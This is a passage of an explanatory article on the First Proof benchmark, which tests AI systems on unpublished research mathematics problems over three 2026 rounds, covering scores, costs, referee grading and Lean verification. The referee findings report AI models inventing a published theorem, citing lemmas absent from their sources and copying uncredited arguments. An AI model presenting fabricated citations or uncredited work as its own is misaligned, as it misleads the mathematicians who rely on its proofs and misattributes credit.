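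Published totals for how many problems AI solved vary. Scientific American's March article says "as many as eight", at least partially. If that total includes the outside teams, the companies also solved the one problem those teams added, so it was not problem 3. A Harvard FAS article about Lauren Williams gives a more cautious figure of "at least six of 10".

No single system solved eight problems. Anyone with both companies' answers would still have needed an expert to choose between them, most obviously on problem 7, where OpenAI's attempt gives a supposed example of something Aletheia proved impossible.

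### Why did the companies do better than the public?

Scientific American suggests that the companies may have solved eight problems while the public solved three because the companies had better unreleased models, better harnesses, or undisclosed help from mathematicians. More computation could also explain the gap.

Aletheia A is the best evidence of how much a harness and computation help, because it used the same base model as the public Gemini 3 Deep Think. Aletheia A solved problems 2 and 5, which neither public model solved from a single prompt. If the First Proof team tested that same version of Deep Think in early February, then a harness with plenty of computation can help the same base model solve at least two more problems.

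The effect of the harness is hard to separate from the effect of computation, because a harness runs models many times. Aletheia used more computation on every answer than it had on its earlier solution to problem 1051 in a public collection of Paul Erdős's problems. Problem 7 took about ten times more than the team had ever seen. The outside teams also had harnesses and gained only one problem, so repeated drafting and checking are not enough by themselves. Those teams had a week to build their harnesses, and probably much less computation. Harnesses also helped in the second batch, where *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that its system solved six problems and a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four.

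Computation mattered less on easier problems. Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff, two of Feng's co-authors, had the public Deep Think model produce several answers to problem 10, then asked it to compare and combine the two strongest. The combined answer was as efficient as Aletheia A's and took far less computation to produce, although Mokhtari and Woodruff had guided the process.

Aletheia B alone solved five problems without any human intervention, so human help cannot explain most of Google's score. Human help is a serious possible explanation for OpenAI's score, especially on problem 6, where a prompt named the method. Problems 4 and 6 are also the best evidence that OpenAI had a stronger model, since both versions of Aletheia failed on them. OpenAI changed the model, the number of tries and the human involvement together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed.

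Part of the gap may exist because specialists had good reason to read proofs from OpenAI and Google, while a correct proof by an unknown amateur could easily have gone unread. The three solutions credited to the public are only those that somebody noticed and verified.

### What were the correct proofs like?

Mohammed Abouzaid's remark that the correct AI proofs had a 19th-century flavour appeared on 14 February, four days before Google released its solutions. He was probably referring mainly to the answers to problems 9 and 10 from his team's own tests. The description suits those answers, which rely on determinants and on choosing an efficient order of multiplication.

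It suits Aletheia's proof for problem 7 much less well. That proof derives a contradiction by showing that a certain whole number must be even and must also be 1 or −1. Showing that it must be 1 or −1 depends on a deep theorem that Gennadi Kasparov published in 1988.

But Abouzaid was drawing a contrast with *building* 21st-century mathematics, and a proof can use modern theory without adding to it. His own solution to problem 8 illustrates the difference because he designed it for others to extend. In the second batch, by contrast, an AI system carried out a strategy that the problem's authors had rejected as too tedious.

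### Is it better to decline than to answer everything?

OpenAI published an attempt at all ten problems, while Aletheia returned nothing for four. (Scientific American's March article mistakenly says both companies answered all ten.) Feng and colleagues designed Aletheia to hold back doubtful answers. They suspect that many mathematicians would accept a system that solves fewer problems if its answers were more reliable, because experts have little time to check them.

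If checking each attempt takes ten hours, checking all ten of OpenAI's takes 100 hours. That yields five correct proofs, or one per 20 hours, assuming the four attempts without a verdict are wrong. Checking Aletheia B's six answers takes 60 hours and also yields five correct proofs, or one per 12 hours. Checking Aletheia A's six answers takes 60 hours and yields four, or one per 15 hours.

Five of the six attempts on OpenAI's original shortlist still stand, the same share as for Aletheia B. But OpenAI needed experts to draw up its shortlist, while Aletheia filtered its answers automatically. Declining to answer spares experts this first round of reading. They still need to check the remaining answers, since three of the twelve that Aletheia let through were not acceptable.

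Declining to answer also has a drawback, because a failed proof may contain a good idea. OpenAI's attempt at problem 1 uses nearly the same test as the human proof, so a mathematician could still learn the right approach from it even if it turns out to have a gap.

In some cases Aletheia reported that it had found no solution, and in others it ran out of time, so a missing answer does not always reflect doubt. Feng and colleagues do not specify which happened on which problem. The difference matters to a mathematician because more time might help on the problems where it ran out.

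On problem 6, GPT-5.2 Pro stated that it had no answer and proved a partial result instead, which is more useful than pretending to have an answer or returning nothing.

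## What did later, controlled tests show?

The First Proof organisers held two more rounds in 2026 and ran the AI systems themselves in both. OpenAI's public models solved five of ten new problems in June and seven of ten in October, with one fixed prompt and no human help. OpenAI also separately published hundreds of results. A computer has checked many of those proofs, but they came from unreleased models, and the company has disclosed few of the prompts.

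### The June rules

OpenAI's February attempts had three weaknesses as evidence: staff had given the model an unmeasured amount of help, outsiders could not use it, and the checking was informal. The organisers wanted more transparency and tighter controls in the next round, according to Harvard FAS, and set up a non-profit, the First Proof Foundation, to oversee it.

For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues accepted only systems that relied on models anyone could use by 28 May. Each system received ten problems as text files and had 24 hours to return its answers, with no further exchange. The team ran the code on servers it rented and published the logs. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a general prompt for a complete, rigorous proof with careful citations. The team used the same prompt on all ten problems, so the prompt could not contain a hint like February's about barrier arguments.

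The other three entrants were academic harnesses: ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, and one each from UCLA and Princeton. Neither Google nor Anthropic entered. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro is public, but Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes it as several models combined in a framework that outsiders cannot inspect.

The organisers again used solved but unpublished problems, this time with human proofs of up to eight pages. In April they had tested candidate problems on somewhat weaker public models, under an arrangement that barred the companies from keeping any data. Those models solved none of the ten problems that made the final list.

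Thirty specialists, three for each problem, gathered at Harvard to grade the answers. They knew each system only by an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and two or three of them read each answer. Referees could call an answer essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. The organisers told them to consider a revision minor if they would trust a competent specialist to fix the error without checking the correction. Google's experts had no such rule in February, when they disagreed about Aletheia's proof for problem 8.

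Nature called the round the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

### Five problems for $117

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro earned a pass, meaning minor revisions or better, on five problems. The numbers below refer to the June problems, which differ from February's.

| Problem | Field | Verdict | Main findings on ChatGPT's answer |
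| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Computability theory | Minor revisions | Correct and well written, but omits closely related papers |
| 2 | Discrete geometry | Minor revisions | Correct, but follows an earlier proof without acknowledging it |
| 3 | Discrete probability | Rejected | Two key lemmas do not appear in the sources cited for them |
| 4 | Metric geometry | Rejected | Invents a published theorem equivalent to the problem |
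| 5 | Stochastic equations | Rejected | Misstates a published result at the hardest step |
| 6 | Lattice theory | Essentially flawless | Correct, with little explanation of the ideas |
| 7 | Combinatorial topology | Essentially flawless | Correct, but has no figures |
| 8 | Matroids | Rejected | Replaces the crucial step with a vague paragraph |
| 9 | Algebraic combinatorics | Minor revisions | Correct, with a different formula from the human one |
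| 10 | Von Neumann algebras | Major revisions | Has a coherent strategy but does not prove the central lemmas |

Scientific American gave the score as "four to five" because of borderline verdicts, but the team's tables suggest another reason for the range. ChatGPT's answer to problem 6 came from a separate retry, so counting only first runs gives four. ProofCouncil returned nothing on the same problem because OpenAI's servers kept producing errors, and a similar fault probably explains ChatGPT's retry. If so, the retry gave the model no unfair advantage, and five is the better figure. First Proof's October announcement also implies five, since it says OpenAI's model improved by two problems to reach seven.

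ChatGPT's ten answers cost between $8 and $16 each. The UCLA harness, which used the same base model, passed the same five problems as ChatGPT but cost $4,799, 41 times ChatGPT's total. ProofCouncil passed six for $3,186, including problems 3 and 5, which the other two failed. Its proof for problem 5 impressed the referees because it took a new approach and established a stronger intermediate result than the human proof. The referees rejected its answer to problem 4, which cost $951.

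### What the referees complained about

Citations were the most persistent problem. Referees found missing or wrong ones in nine of ChatGPT's ten answers, and in the worst cases the proof rested almost entirely on a false citation. For problem 4, ChatGPT attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. The invented theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, so the rest of the argument was trivial.

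The error in problem 5 was much harder to see, and the referees thought a non-expert would struggle to find it. ChatGPT cited a real result that holds for "almost every" starting point but used it as if it held for every one. Extending the result to the exceptional points was the main difficulty of the problem.

Other answers were correct but took their ideas from uncredited work. Richard Schwartz had adapted problem 2 from his own solution to an old conjecture about paper Möbius bands. Some systems copied his argument closely enough to keep his labels for the sides of a figure. ChatGPT cited his paper, but only as background to a different part of the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues write that people would have called some of these answers plagiarism if a human had submitted them.

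Citation faults alone could not make an answer fail, because the organisers had ruled that a comprehensible, correct proof must get at least "minor revisions", however bad its citations. In February they had required proofs to meet the literature's standards of both rigour and scholarship. On a strict reading of that requirement, ChatGPT's June score would fall from five to one, because only its answer to problem 7 was both correct and free of citation faults.

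### The October round

The third batch allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes a procedure similar to June's, except that referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. They graded five systems, and each of the ten problems was solved by at least one.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's public model, solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, which now used Astra with models from Anthropic and Google, solved nine for $1,888, so the two extra problems cost about $926 each. But a harness doesn't always help. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that MerLean, another academic harness that used Astra, solved only four. Siege, Anthropic's entry, submitted five answers and got three right. The fifth system, Humanize, ran on the open-weight model Kimi K3 and solved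 none, at a cost of about $2,000.

The organisers introduced negative scores to discourage systems from submitting wrong answers. Referees rated correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), some of whom had built UCLA's June entry, explain in *From Solvers to Research* that a blank scored zero, as did a partial result that the system acknowledged as partial.

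Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. A system with a 30% chance of being right should leave the problem blank, because answering would score −0.4 on average. With a 70% chance, answering would average 0.4. The system should answer only when its chance of being right is above one half, so it will score higher if it can accurately estimate how reliable its own proofs are.

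The published totals don't reflect this incentive, because a blank and a wrong answer both count as "not solved". A system with seven right answers and three blanks would score 7 points, while one with seven right and three wrong would score 4, but both would be reported as seven out of ten. Siege's total of three is well below Astra's seven, but it lost no points for its five blanks. Those blanks also saved referees at least ten readings, because two or three referees read each answer.

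Citations had improved by October but were still weak. Reviewers judged them adequate in four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. The writing was weaker still, and about a third of ProofCouncil's answers got a negative average score for exposition.

### Why the scores do not form a curve

Almost everything about the test changed along with the model, so OpenAI's scores of five, five and seven aren't good evidence that the company made no progress between February and June and then improved.

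| | February | June | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI system | Internal model, with ChatGPT's help on some attempts | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
| Length limit for human proofs | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Tries | Several on some problems, with staff choosing the best | One, plus the retry on problem 6 | One |
| Human help | Some, unmeasured | None | None |
| Basis of the score | OpenAI's experts and public discussion | Editors' verdicts from referee reports | Average referee scores |
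| Solved | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Even the two refereed rounds are hard to compare, and Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling them. Each round used new problems, and nobody knows whether the October set was harder. Comparing proof lengths wouldn't show this, because a longer proof may be harder to find or may just have more routine steps.

With only ten problems, the score also depends heavily on luck. If a system had a 60% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, it would solve five or fewer 37% of the time and seven or more 38% of the time. A rise from five to seven could easily happen without any improvement in the system.

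A fairer comparison is between public models that worked from a single prompt. They solved two problems in February, five in June and seven in October, although the February figure combines the best answers from two models and two prompts. The rise is large enough that much of it is probably real progress, especially since the length limit more than doubled. The exact amount of progress is unknown, because measuring it would require running the old and new models on the same unpublished problems and having the same referees grade them.

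Comparisons within a round are much more reliable. Astra and ProofCouncil were tested on the same ten October problems in the same week, so differences in problem difficulty don't explain the two-problem gap between them.

### OpenAI's ten results in August

While First Proof was tightening its rules, OpenAI moved from solved problems to open ones. In early August it announced ten results from an unreleased version of Astra, on questions such as how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost of finding all ten solutions at about $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, but the company says the model generated the mathematical arguments.

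In a blog post named after the announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) complained that OpenAI had not published the prompts or said how many problems the model had failed to solve. Willison also took the $2,000 to be the cost of each result, but OpenAI's wording indicates that it was the total cost.

The doubts about an unreleased model soon became less important. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported the public release of GPT-6 Astra in early September. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* quotes Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, as saying that the public model Claude Fable had reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours, from a generic prompt and without internet access or human help. Alpöge works for a competitor, but if his account is right, those results did not require an unreleased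 model or an expert's hint.

Each of the ten results came with a proof in Lean, the language that Archon later used for the February proofs of problems 4 and 6. The results still led to a dispute about credit. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University accused the company of effectively plagiarising an argument about ball packing from a 2016 paper that Miller had co-written. Other mathematicians found that the key step of one group theory result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, and later corrected the wording.

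### The 372 problems of October

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so it reported results on roughly 9% of them. Disclosing that total makes the release more informative than August's, which gave only successes.

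The papers came from another internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that the company said most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

Outsiders can check that statement in very few cases. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs, and OpenAI's announcement mentions ten summaries of the model's reasoning but no prompts. Staff could hardly have coached the model through 4,000 problems as they did through ten in February, but a single prompt can contain a useful hint. For more than 97% of the problems, nobody outside the company can rule that out.

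Lean proofs covered about 42% of the release at first. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) puts this at 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts. Many of the problems have more than one manuscript, so the share of *problems* with a checked solution may be quite different. Within days OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error and revised more than a dozen others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for research mathematics.

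Human readers need to check the other manuscripts, as they did the February attempts. Some of the manuscripts also depend on one another. The 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. An error in either could invalidate the paper's proof.

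### What a Lean proof settles

Lean checks every step of a proof, so an author can't skip a step by calling it standard. A cited theorem must either have its own formal proof or appear in the list of assumptions, where a reader can see it.

This removes the main difficulty that experts had with the February texts. A complete Lean version of OpenAI's attempt at problem 1, for example, would settle whether the estimates it cites imply its central proposition. On problem 2, the model could not have completed a Lean proof that relied on the false step, so OpenAI would have learned of the gap before announcing that the attempt was likely correct. The overstated citations that referees found in June would also fail in Lean.

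As with problem 6, people still have to check that the formal statement is the intended one. For example, Lean's square root for whole numbers rounds down, so the square root of 2 becomes 1. Someone who used it by mistake instead of the ordinary square root could get a valid proof of a much easier theorem. The error could have been subtler in February's problem 5, where one version of Aletheia used an outdated definition. Lean would have accepted a correct proof about that definition without any sign that a different one was intended.

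But reading a statement takes far less work than reading a proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that OpenAI's August files list twelve main results with their assumptions, so a reader can check twelve statements instead of 249 pages. When OpenAI published the files, only AI agents had checked that the formal versions matched the ordinary ones. One of the October results excludes zeros of the Riemann zeta function from a whole strip of the plane. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so a mistranslation would probably be easy to spot.

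A Lean proof does not show who had the ideas, so it cannot resolve the disputes over February's prompts or August's credits. It would be equally valid if a person had suggested the method or the argument came from an uncited paper. It also may not help anyone understand the result. Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the formal version of a different proof, which Alpöge had publicised, "is making the community confident that the statement is correct", but that the effort to digest the proof had only just begun.
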